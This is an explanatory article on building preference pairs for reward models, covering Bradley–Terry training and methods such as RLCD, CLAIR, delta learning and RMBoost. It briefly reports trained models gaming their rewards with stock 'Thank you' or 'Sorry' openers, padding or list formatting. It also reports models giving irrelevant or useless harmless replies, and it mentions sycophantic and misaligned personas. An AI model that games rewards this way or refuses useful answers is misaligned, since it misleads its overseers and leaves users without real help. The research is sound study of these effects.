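# Constructing preference pairs that differ in a chosen attribute

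## How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. This makes the model fluent but doesn't make its answers helpful or honest, so developers train it further using judgements of its answers. The most common kind of judgement is a comparison, in which a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, form a *preference pair*. The label can come from a person, another AI system, or a rule that sets in advance which response counts as better; *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists all three sources. Comparisons are easier to give than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a rater who could not choose between a 7.3 and an 8.1 may still be confident about which of two responses is more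 accurate.

A *reward model* is usually a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a single score. Developers train it to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. They then use its scores to train or steer a second model, the *policy*, which users interact with. The pairs influence the policy only through these scores, so a distinction the reward model hasn't learned can't reliably affect the policy.

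Constructing preference pairs means deliberately producing two responses that differ in a chosen quality, or *attribute*, such as accuracy, length or candour about uncertainty. The reason for doing this is the arithmetic of how a reward model learns.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r for the score. The model's predicted probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is

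P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 when the model scores the preferred response three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when the preferred response scores three points lower.

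The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Zhao shows that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Subtracting one score from the other also removes anything else that the two responses have in common.

### Why an attribute that never differs teaches nothing

The simplest reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of its attributes, r = w·f, where f lists how much of each attribute the response has and w lists the weight given to each attribute. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this idea to Springall, who in 1973 wrote a competitor's ability as a weighted sum of features.

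Now let d = f(chosen) − f(rejected), the difference in attributes within a pair. The score gap is w·d, and the loss on the pair is −log σ(w·d). Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), and the slope of w·d with respect to w is simply d, so one step with step size η is

w ← w + η · (1 − σ(w·d)) · d.

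The middle factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. It is large when the two scores are close and shrinks as the model becomes confident, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a built-in concentration on hard examples. But this factor is one number for the whole pair. How the step divides among the weights depends on d alone. Where an attribute is equal in both responses its entry in d is zero, and its weight does not move. If it is equal in every pair, the weight ends training where it began. (Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. That moves the weight, but it adds no information about the attribute.)

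Suppose a reward model scores answers to medical questions on two attributes. Accuracy is 1 if the facts are right and 0 if not. Candour about uncertainty is 1 if the response states plainly where the evidence is lacking, and 0 if it states everything with the same confidence. Both weights start at 0 and the step size is 1. Four ordinary pairs come first, then one constructed pair. Each bracket gives accuracy, then candour.

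| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference d | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0) |
| 2, ordinary | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0) |
| 3, ordinary | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.17, 0) |
| 4, ordinary | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| 5, constructed | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.41, 0.50) |

Candour is not rare in the ordinary pairs. Four of their eight responses have it. It just never separates a chosen response from the rejected one beside it, and a thousand more pairs of the same sort would push up the accuracy weight and leave the candour weight at 0. After pair 4, two accurate answers score 1.41 each whether or not they admit doubt, and the predicted preference between them is a coin toss. After pair 5 the candid one scores 1.91 and the prediction rises to 62%. (Whether 0.50 is the right weight to set beside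 1.41 is a separate matter.)

A pair can also differ in too many attributes. If the chosen response were accurate and candid and the rejected one neither, d would be (1, 1) and training would change both weights by the same amount. Data made only of such pairs would determine the sum of the two weights but not how much each attribute contributed to the preference. A useful constructed pair therefore varies the target attribute and holds the others constant, which is harder with real text than with attributes coded as ones and zeros.

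In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general bound for linear scores on the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. The bound tightens with the square root of the number of pairs, but they compute the distance from the differences d in the data. With only the four ordinary pairs, an error of any size in the candour weight adds nothing to this distance, so the bound holds without limiting that error. They also conclude that someone free to choose the next comparison should look for a pair whose difference the earlier data covered poorly.

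*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies much the same idea to robots that handle objects on a table. The method takes as input a diagnosis of which task features the earlier data left undetermined. It then aims new comparisons at those features and tells the person to attend to them. In simulation and in a user study, it recovered the true reward faster than standard methods of choosing questions. However, it depends on the diagnosis, and any error there carries through.

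### What real pairs leave untested

Real preference data have gaps of this kind, and where they fall depends largely on how developers generate the responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes that vary within a dataset's pairs its measurable preferences. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the labels can't show which the judges prefer. The paper compares two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote sets of four responses with deliberately diverse values, and the pairs differ in content, such as environmental concerns or optimism versus criticism.

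Even when an attribute does vary in ordinary data, a reward model may learn a preference from the labels that nobody intended. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When exactly one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. This imbalance is enough for a reward model to learn to favor list formatting itself.

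In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, after controlling for length. That description covers both honest doubt and evasion, and the annotators may have disliked only the evasion. A reward model trained on those pairs could easily learn to give both lower scores.

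### Neural networks and accidental weights

A real reward model computes many internal features from the text rather than taking candour as a separate input. Its last layer takes a weighted sum of those features. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the features stay fixed, one training step changes the score of any other response in proportion to the overlap between that response's features and the difference in features within the training pair. This is the rule derived above, with internal features in place of attributes. In the paper's experiments, the features could change too, and the results matched the predictions drawn from the rule.

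Attributes share internal features, so training on one can change the score for another. Suppose that accuracy raises feature 1 by one unit, while candour raises feature 2 by one unit and feature 1 by 0.3, perhaps because careful writers in the original training text tended to be both right and frank. The four ordinary pairs then put a weight of 1.41 on feature 1, and a candid response gains 0.3 × 1.41, or about 0.42 points, even though no pair tested candour. If the overlap were −0.3, because expressions of doubt mostly came from people who did not know the answer, the candid response would lose 0.42 points. Candour can also affect the score through its combination with other attributes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows the score to depend on products of attributes, and the product of accuracy and candour differs within pairs 2 and 4 of the table, although candour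 does not.

So the weight a neural network gives an untested attribute is accidental and need not be zero. It depends partly on the language model that the developers started with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same 77,000 or so pairs with the same settings. The Llama version ranked words of achievement and independence higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words of love and friendship higher. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In further runs with a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference substantially, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. Ordinary pairs presumably differ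 in these values now and then, so they test them at least a little. An attribute that no pair tests would have even less to correct its inherited weight.

### How the scores shape behaviour

In reinforcement learning from preferences, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model, known as the reference. Zhao shows that, in the ideal outcome, each response's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two medical answers differ only in candour, a candour weight of 0 leaves their relative probability the same as in the reference. With a weight of 0.50 and β = 1, the odds shift towards the candid answer by a factor of 1.65. An accidental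 weight of −0.42 would shift them towards the less candid answer.

*Best-of-N* sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward model gives candour a weight of 0, the accurate responses tie, and whether the user gets a candid one is a matter of chance.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It inverts the reinforcement learning formula so that the policy's own probabilities imply a score for each response: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry loss trains the policy to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Constructed pairs can be used with either method,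 but what the model learns may generalize differently. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer a few handwritten statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, then reworded the statements. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the scores implied by DPO-style training were right about 2% of the time.

### Ways of making the missing pair

Developers have four main ways of producing a pair like pair 5. They can write opposed prompts, asking a model for one answer that expresses its uncertainty and another that conceals it, and label each response by the prompt that produced it. They can take a single response and revise it so that only the candour changes. They can write a principle calling for candour and use it to generate, label or score responses; in Sun and colleagues' system, the reward model takes the principles as input alongside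 the response. Or they can test an existing reward model for faults and build pairs to correct them, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with padding, jargon and vagueness.

Three questions about such pairs are in dispute. The first is whether they teach the reward model to reward candour itself, and by a sensible amount, or to reward something correlated with it, such as length or a few stock phrases of doubt. The second is whether a preference learned in one domain, such as medical answers, also holds in another, such as legal answers, and whether it carries over to the policy trained with the reward model. The third is whether the method only adds to a list of attributes that a designer has to write. A designer has to think of candour before building pairs for it, and a policy trained hard against an incomplete list may lose whatever the list leaves out.

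## Writing opposed prompts so that the two responses differ

Two responses that a model writes to the same prompt tend to be alike, so a judge comparing them on an attribute such as candour may have no basis for choosing. A person can skip such a pair, but a language model acting as judge usually produces a label anyway. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge reads two responses along with a question, such as which is less harmful, and its probabilities for the two options become the training label. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, both wrote and judged the responses. A user wanted help making a damaging claim about somebody, and both responses helped. The judge still gave one of them a 58% chance of being the better answer, and about 60% of its labels in that experiment were even closer to 50%.

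Yang and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), which changes how the responses are generated so that they differ before anyone labels them. The drawback is that RLCD deliberately produces easier pairs, while the Bradley–Terry update is largest on pairs that are hard for the reward model to rank. Yang and colleagues argue that a hard pair is of little use if its label is nearly random.

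### How RLCD builds a pair

RLCD starts with a base model and a set of conversations that each end where the assistant should reply. It turns each conversation into a positive prompt and a negative prompt, which differ only in a short bracketed description beside the label that opens the assistant's turn. The description is "harmless response" in the positive prompt and "harmful response" in the negative one. The base model answers both prompts. Its answer to the positive prompt becomes the chosen response, and its answer to the negative prompt becomes the rejected one. RLCD assigns these labels without a judge reading the pair, so they are right only if the prompts had the intended effect.

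Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to bring out the attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. The first rule makes the target attribute's entry in the within-pair difference d large, and the second keeps the other entries small. They suggest that it is often better to focus on similar wording, because the model responded to quite small hints.

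Their own prompts do not always isolate one attribute. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. Some pairs contrast a single quality, such as ethical against unethical. Others combine several, such as "helpful, honest, inoffensive" against "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic", so the two responses will differ in helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. To sharpen the contrast, they attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a positive prompt describes the past replies as toxic and the next one as inoffensive. They cut many mentions of politeness after noticing that the trained model raised its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

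When Yang and colleagues narrowed the descriptions to harm alone, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. An irrelevant reply is an easy way to be harmless, and these prompts no longer asked for helpfulness.

The remaining steps are standard. One copy of LLaMA-7B is trained as the reward model on roughly 40,000 constructed pairs per task. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains another copy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

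### Results at two sizes

Yang and colleagues tested the method on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines. They generated the pairs once with LLaMA-7B and once with LLaMA-30B, but trained LLaMA-7B both times. They compared the method mainly with RLAIF, in which the judge was the same size as the generator. They also compared it with context distillation, which fine-tunes the model to imitate the positive responses and does not use the negative ones.

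People compared 200 outputs for each matchup on an eight-point scale, which the paper converts so that the two methods' scores add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5 each. With 7B data, RLCD beat RLAIF by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With 30B data, the scores were much closer, at 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness. Against context distillation with 7B data, RLCD won on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) but roughly tied on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49), so the raters saw no harmlessness benefit from adding the negative half of the pair.

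GPT-4 also judged 1,000 outputs per matchup. The table gives the percentage in which it preferred RLCD. The last two rows come from a test in which Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD pairs but replaced the constructed labels with labels from the RLAIF judge.

| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
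| RLCD pairs relabelled by the judge, 7B data | 86.0 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| RLCD pairs relabelled by the judge, 30B data | 54.6 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

At 7B the constructed labels are clearly better than the judge's. At 30B they are slightly better on harmlessness, slightly worse on helpfulness and considerably worse on outlines. The two 30B rows are also very close on helpfulness and outlines. This suggests, though only indirectly, that once the judge was competent, opposed prompts had little advantage over two ordinary samples on those tasks.

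Two further controls help to explain the 7B result. To test whether RLAIF lost because its samples came from a plain prompt, Yang and colleagues used the positive prompt for both samples. RLCD still won 81.2% of harmlessness comparisons and 89.9% of helpfulness comparisons. To test whether RLAIF lost because its labels were probabilities that expressed weak preferences, while RLCD's were binary, they rounded RLAIF's labels to a definite choice. RLCD still won 85.3% of harmlessness comparisons. The remaining explanation is the contrast between RLCD's two prompts and the label that comes with it.

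The reward models look less impressive than the win rates. On 2,000 pairs from an earlier set of human comparisons, RLCD's 7B reward model agreed with the human choice on harmlessness 52.4% of the time, against 35.6% for RLAIF's. Much of that gap exists because the RLAIF model ranked most pairs backwards. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small judge, asked which response is less harmful, sometimes picks the worse one because it responds to the word "harmful". With preference data from a 30B model, agreement was 55.9% for RLCD and 45.7% for RLAIF. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt raised RLAIF to 57.0%, above RLCD, but the resulting language model mostly gave one stock reply that was harmless and useless.

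Training on the pairs may have made replies longer as well as more helpful. With preference data generated by a 7B model, RLCD's replies to helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 35 for RLAIF's.

### When a constructed label beats a judge

An appendix to the paper explains why labelling by prompt might succeed where a judge fails. Suppose a single number measures the attribute, and its values across a model's responses to a given prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The judge sees each response's true value plus an independent error, also with standard deviation 1, and prefers the response whose value appears higher.

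If the true gap between two responses to the same prompt is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and so is the error in the judge's estimate of the gap, the judge picks the right response in 75% of pairs. It is wrong only when the error points against the true gap, which happens half the time, and is larger than the gap, which happens in half of those cases. Most of this accuracy comes from easy pairs. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the judge is right only 52.8% of the time when the two responses' true values lie within 0.2 of each other.

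Now suppose that responses to the positive prompt average 3 units higher than responses to the negative one. The gap between chosen and rejected is normal with mean 3 and variance 2, and the label is right whenever the gap is above zero. The probability of that is

P(label right) = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 98%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Prompts this far apart give good labels overall, as expected. Even on close pairs, knowing which prompt produced which response is better evidence than a noisy reading of both. If two responses are 0.1 apart, the chosen one is e^(3 × 0.1) ≈ 1.35 times as likely to be ahead as behind under this distribution, so the label is right with probability 1.35/2.35, or 57.4%. Yang and colleagues' simulation gives the same figure for all pairs within 0.2. But close pairs become scarce, falling from about 11% of the pairs from a single prompt to about 1.2% of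 the pairs from prompts 3 units apart.

Actual prompts were much less than 3 units apart. Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and checked how often it agreed with the constructed labels. On harmlessness, it agreed with 54% of them at 7B and 60% at 30B, which in the formula above correspond to prompts about 0.14 and 0.36 units apart. The labels' true accuracy may well be higher, since the separate reward model makes mistakes and its human raters answered a somewhat different question from the one in the prompts. Even so, 3 units is best read as an illustration rather than an estimate for LLaMA.

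The same formula implies that prompts have to be about 0.95 units apart before constructed labels are as accurate as a judge that is right 75% of the time. The measured accuracies imply smaller separations, even on helpfulness, where agreement was 68% at 7B and 74% at 30B. RLCD still won because the real judge was much worse than the one in the appendix. The real judge's harmlessness labels agreed with the separate reward model only 44% of the time at 7B and 46% at 30B. The case for labelling by construction therefore rests partly on how poor this particular judge was, and it weakens as judges improve.

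Wrong labels also limit how strong a preference the reward model can learn. Suppose every pair in the linear model differs by one unit in a single attribute. If 54% of the labels are right, the attribute's weight settles at ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. If 98% are right, the weight is near 4. If only 44% are right, the weight is −0.24, and the reward model scores the wrong response higher, much as RLAIF's harmlessness models did.

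Yang and colleagues suggest making the contrast between the prompts milder for larger models, whose responses and judgements probably vary less, so that the pairs don't become trivial. With a strong enough judge, a developer could even deliberately make the two responses more similar.

Many developers now create contrast by selecting among sampled responses. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese models, describes sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them with a 120-billion-parameter judge and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest. The developers discard a pair if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains a model to reframe how people explain events in their lives, drops any pair whose scores differ by less than 0.5. Selection works well when the samples already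 vary. If none of a model's answers admits doubt, the highest-scoring one won't either, and the developer has to change how the answers are generated.

### A written character against the default one

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided version of the method to give a model a personality. Each of its 11 personas, among them humorous, sycophantic, loving and deliberately misaligned, has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution, for example, includes a statement about being willing to tease gently. The chosen response comes from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which reads the constitution and answers the prompt in character. The rejected response comes from the model in training, which answers the same prompt without instructions. DPO then trains that model on the pairs. Because there is no negative prompt, each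 pair contrasts the persona with the model's ordinary manner rather than with an opposite persona.

In a second stage, Maiya and colleagues had the newly trained model write about its own character and converse with itself, then fine-tuned it on 12,000 of these texts. They applied both stages to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

To measure the effect, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's reply. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and used the results to give each trait an Elo rating, as in chess. Training raised the ratings of traits that the constitution described and lowered those of opposing traits, even though the constitutions mainly describe desired traits. Training also made the three models more alike. With the loving constitution,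 the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

Those results are for both stages together, but a separate test shows the effect of the preference pairs alone. Maiya and colleagues inserted an out-of-character reply from the original model into a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. After DPO alone, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. The second stage raised these to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. So the pairs alone taught the persona, but the models lost it more easily than they did after both stages.

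They report little or no loss of general ability, except with the misaligned persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. The benchmarks mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one.

Unlike in RLCD, the two responses come from different models, the teacher GLM and the student, so they differ in vocabulary, length and knowledge as well as persona. This makes it harder to tell which difference caused a change in the trained student. The teacher and student were the same for every persona, so differences between the trained models must come from the constitutions. For example, the flourishing model became more concerned with ethics and the loving one became gentler. A change common to all 11 personas could come from either the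 constitutions or the differences between GLM and the student. Using GLM's answers without a constitution as the chosen responses would separate the two effects.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

The contrast between two responses can also come entirely from the difference between the models that wrote them. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses even when it can already write a better one than either.

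The first test uses an easily counted attribute, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B produced an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three sections was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. Reversing the labels cut it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three sections left it at 6.1. The pairs favoring three sections over two showed that more sections were better but not how many to write, and the model trained on them ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

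In the larger experiments, the pairs differ in general quality. Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate the chosen responses to about 265,000 prompts and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate the rejected ones, without a judge. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model about as capable as the 3B one, on these pairs raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which drew on models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised the same model's average to 63.0.

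Model size is a rough but usable guide to response quality. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than training on the size-based labels. Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from different pairings of Qwen models. Gains grew with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. There, both responses were far better than anything the trained model could write, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

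They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Training the student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker one's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the true direction, even when both teachers are poor. It also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly at right angles to the student's own and do little harm if training stops early enough. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The assumption that errors are random is generous, because language models learn from much the same text and probably share many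 of their mistakes.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI adopted the approach for its open models. For the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Fine-tuning a 7B development model on the chosen responses alone lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO also raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3, but it lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

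For the version of their model that answers without lengthy reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs chosen by a GPT judge. They used a newer judge and better models to write the responses, but the resulting data was no better than their old data. They think the responses had all become so good that they differed too little, which is the problem RLCD set out to solve. They fixed this by always including responses from weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one. They also found that the larger Qwen model wrote longer responses, so for chat they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

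### Named attributes and overall quality

These designs all create a difference on purpose, but only some of them specify what the difference is.

| Design | Chosen response | Rejected response | Intended difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD (Yang and colleagues) | Base model, positive prompt | Same model, negative prompt | A named attribute or small bundle |
| Character training (Maiya and colleagues) | Larger model with a constitution | Model in training, no instructions | A named persona |
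| Heading test (Geng and colleagues) | Three bold sections | Two bold sections | A named attribute |
| Weak-model pairs (Geng and colleagues) | Small model | Smaller model | Overall quality |
| Olmo 3 reasoning data (Ettinger and colleagues) | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Overall quality |
| Judge selection (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*) | Highest-scoring sample | Lowest-scoring sample | Overall helpfulness or safety |

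Geng and colleagues read through their best dataset and found no single respect in which the 3B model's responses were always better. Some were correct where the smaller model's were wrong, some gave more detail, and some showed working where the smaller model gave only an answer. That variety suits a developer who wants a generally better model, but it leaves to chance which response in a pair has more of any particular attribute.

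For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to prompt into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. Training on pairs that prefer the 3B model's responses cut Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the preferred responses were less safe than the rejected ones. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3B resists such attempts better than Llama 1B, and training on Llama pairs still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts are part of the cause, since the original Tülu 3 data used the same prompts and also lowered the score.

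A developer who used a larger and a smaller Qwen model to create pairs for teaching candour would not know in advance which model would be more candid. The larger one might admit doubt more often, or it might sound more certain, so the developer would have to measure candour in the pairs. Opposed prompts at least target candour directly, but the two answers are still written separately and may also differ in their facts, length and conclusions. Editing a single answer would keep much more of this constant.

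## Revising one response so that only the chosen attribute changes

Opposed prompts make two responses differ, but they do not limit how many attributes differ, and the preference label applies to all the differences together. Suppose ten attributes always differ together, their weights all start at zero, and training ends with the chosen response scoring three points higher. Each attribute then has a weight of 0.3. If two new responses differ only in candour, the model predicts a 57% chance that the candid one is preferred. If the training pairs had differed only in candour, its weight would be 3 and the prediction would be 95%.

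*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a credit assignment problem and argues that the two responses in a pair should have as few irrelevant differences as possible.

Editing a text to create such a contrast is an idea from text classification. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews had learned to use a film's genre to predict the reviewer's opinion. Classifiers trained on both the originals and the rewrites relied on genre less, because each review and its rewrite concern the same film but have opposite labels. Training on the rewrites alone did not fix the problem. In preference data, the original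 and the rewrite form a single pair, so the features they share cancel out when the two are compared.

### Revising the policy's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). The policy's answer to a prompt becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then revises that answer, changing as little as it can, and the revision becomes the chosen response. In their experiments, the policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4-turbo.

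In one CLAIR example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer first counts two Parisian restaurants, then three a line later. The revision corrects the first count and keeps the outline and conclusion. It also adds an unrequested remark about the city's status as a culinary capital, because the reviser was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. CLAIR as tested therefore reduces the number of incidental differences between the responses but doesn't isolate an attribute. A developer who wanted to teach candour would have to ask the reviser to improve only candour.

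To test the method, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **CLAIR** pairs Llama's answer with GPT-4-turbo's revision of it.
- **On-policy judge** pairs two of Llama's own answers, and GPT-4-turbo picks the better one.
- **Off-policy judge** uses answers by other models, mostly weaker than Llama, with judgements that already existed.
- **Stronger preferred** pairs Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch.

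The last dataset is the important control. Like CLAIR's, its chosen responses come from GPT-4-turbo, but they aren't revisions, so any advantage CLAIR has over this dataset can't be due only to the quality of GPT-4-turbo's writing.

They trained Llama on each dataset in several ways. DPO only widens the gap between the two implied scores, so it can succeed while making the chosen response less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. Their own alternative, APO-zero, removes this freedom. Its loss is

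loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)),

where r is the same implied score that DPO uses. Each response has its own term, so training pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. A third approach ignores the rejected responses and fine-tunes the model to imitate the chosen ones.

The table gives the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers on which Llama started at 41.45%. The second column gives the token overlap between the two responses, and the third gives the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

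| Dataset | Token overlap | Character edits | DPO | APO-zero | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 | −1.95 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

The best result, a gain of 7.65 points, closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. In the control, training on the contrast between GPT-4-turbo's fresh answers and Llama's answers made Llama worse. Imitating the same fresh answers helped, so the answers themselves were not the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the closeness of the paired responses was a major reason for CLAIR's success.

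That conclusion needs some qualification. CLAIR's revisions are not very minimal, since by token overlap they are only slightly closer to the original than a second sample from Llama is. With DPO, CLAIR did much worse than the on-policy judge. On a later version of the benchmark, the two were about level with DPO (5.05 and 5.20), and CLAIR's lead with APO-zero shrank to 0.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, the best on-policy result (a gain of 7.63) beat the best CLAIR result (5.08). The table also reports the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by their score on the benchmark itself. Averaged over all the checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points, still the highest average of any combination tested.

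The control's failure is also hard to reconcile with Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues paired freely written answers from a large Qwen model with those of a tiny one and improved a third model with DPO. The results may differ because Olmo 3's rejected responses came from a much weaker model. In the stronger-preferred data, the rejected responses are the policy's own, so training makes its usual way of answering less likely, including whatever was good about it. CLAIR also rejects the policy's own answers, but its chosen responses keep most of what was good in them. If this is right, close pairs matter most when the rejected response is one the policy would normally give.

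### Choosing the label before writing the second response

CLAIR trained the policy directly, so its results don't show whether revised pairs improve a separate reward model. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RMBoost*. Their method generates one response, then decides whether a second will be better or worse. A language model receives the first response, this decision and a list of quality criteria. It selects a few of the criteria and writes a second response that is better or worse on those, as decided.

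In their example, the first response summarizes a Reddit post about an expensive tow. The writer's parents had called a breakdown service, but while they waited, a police officer made them use another company. The model has to write a worse summary, and it chooses coverage and accuracy as the attributes to worsen. The new summary is almost the same but leaves out the call to the breakdown service, which is why the family felt cheated.

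RMBoost's aim differs from CLAIR's. Shen and colleagues want accurate labels and varied pairs, and they tell the model to change several qualities if it likes. They describe the method as a trade. When a judge labels two ordinary samples, the responses are typical of the model but some labels are wrong. When a model writes the second response to fit a label, the label is usually right but the response may be untypical. They measure how untypical with the ratio

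β = P(second response | prompt, first response, label, instructions) / P(second response | prompt).

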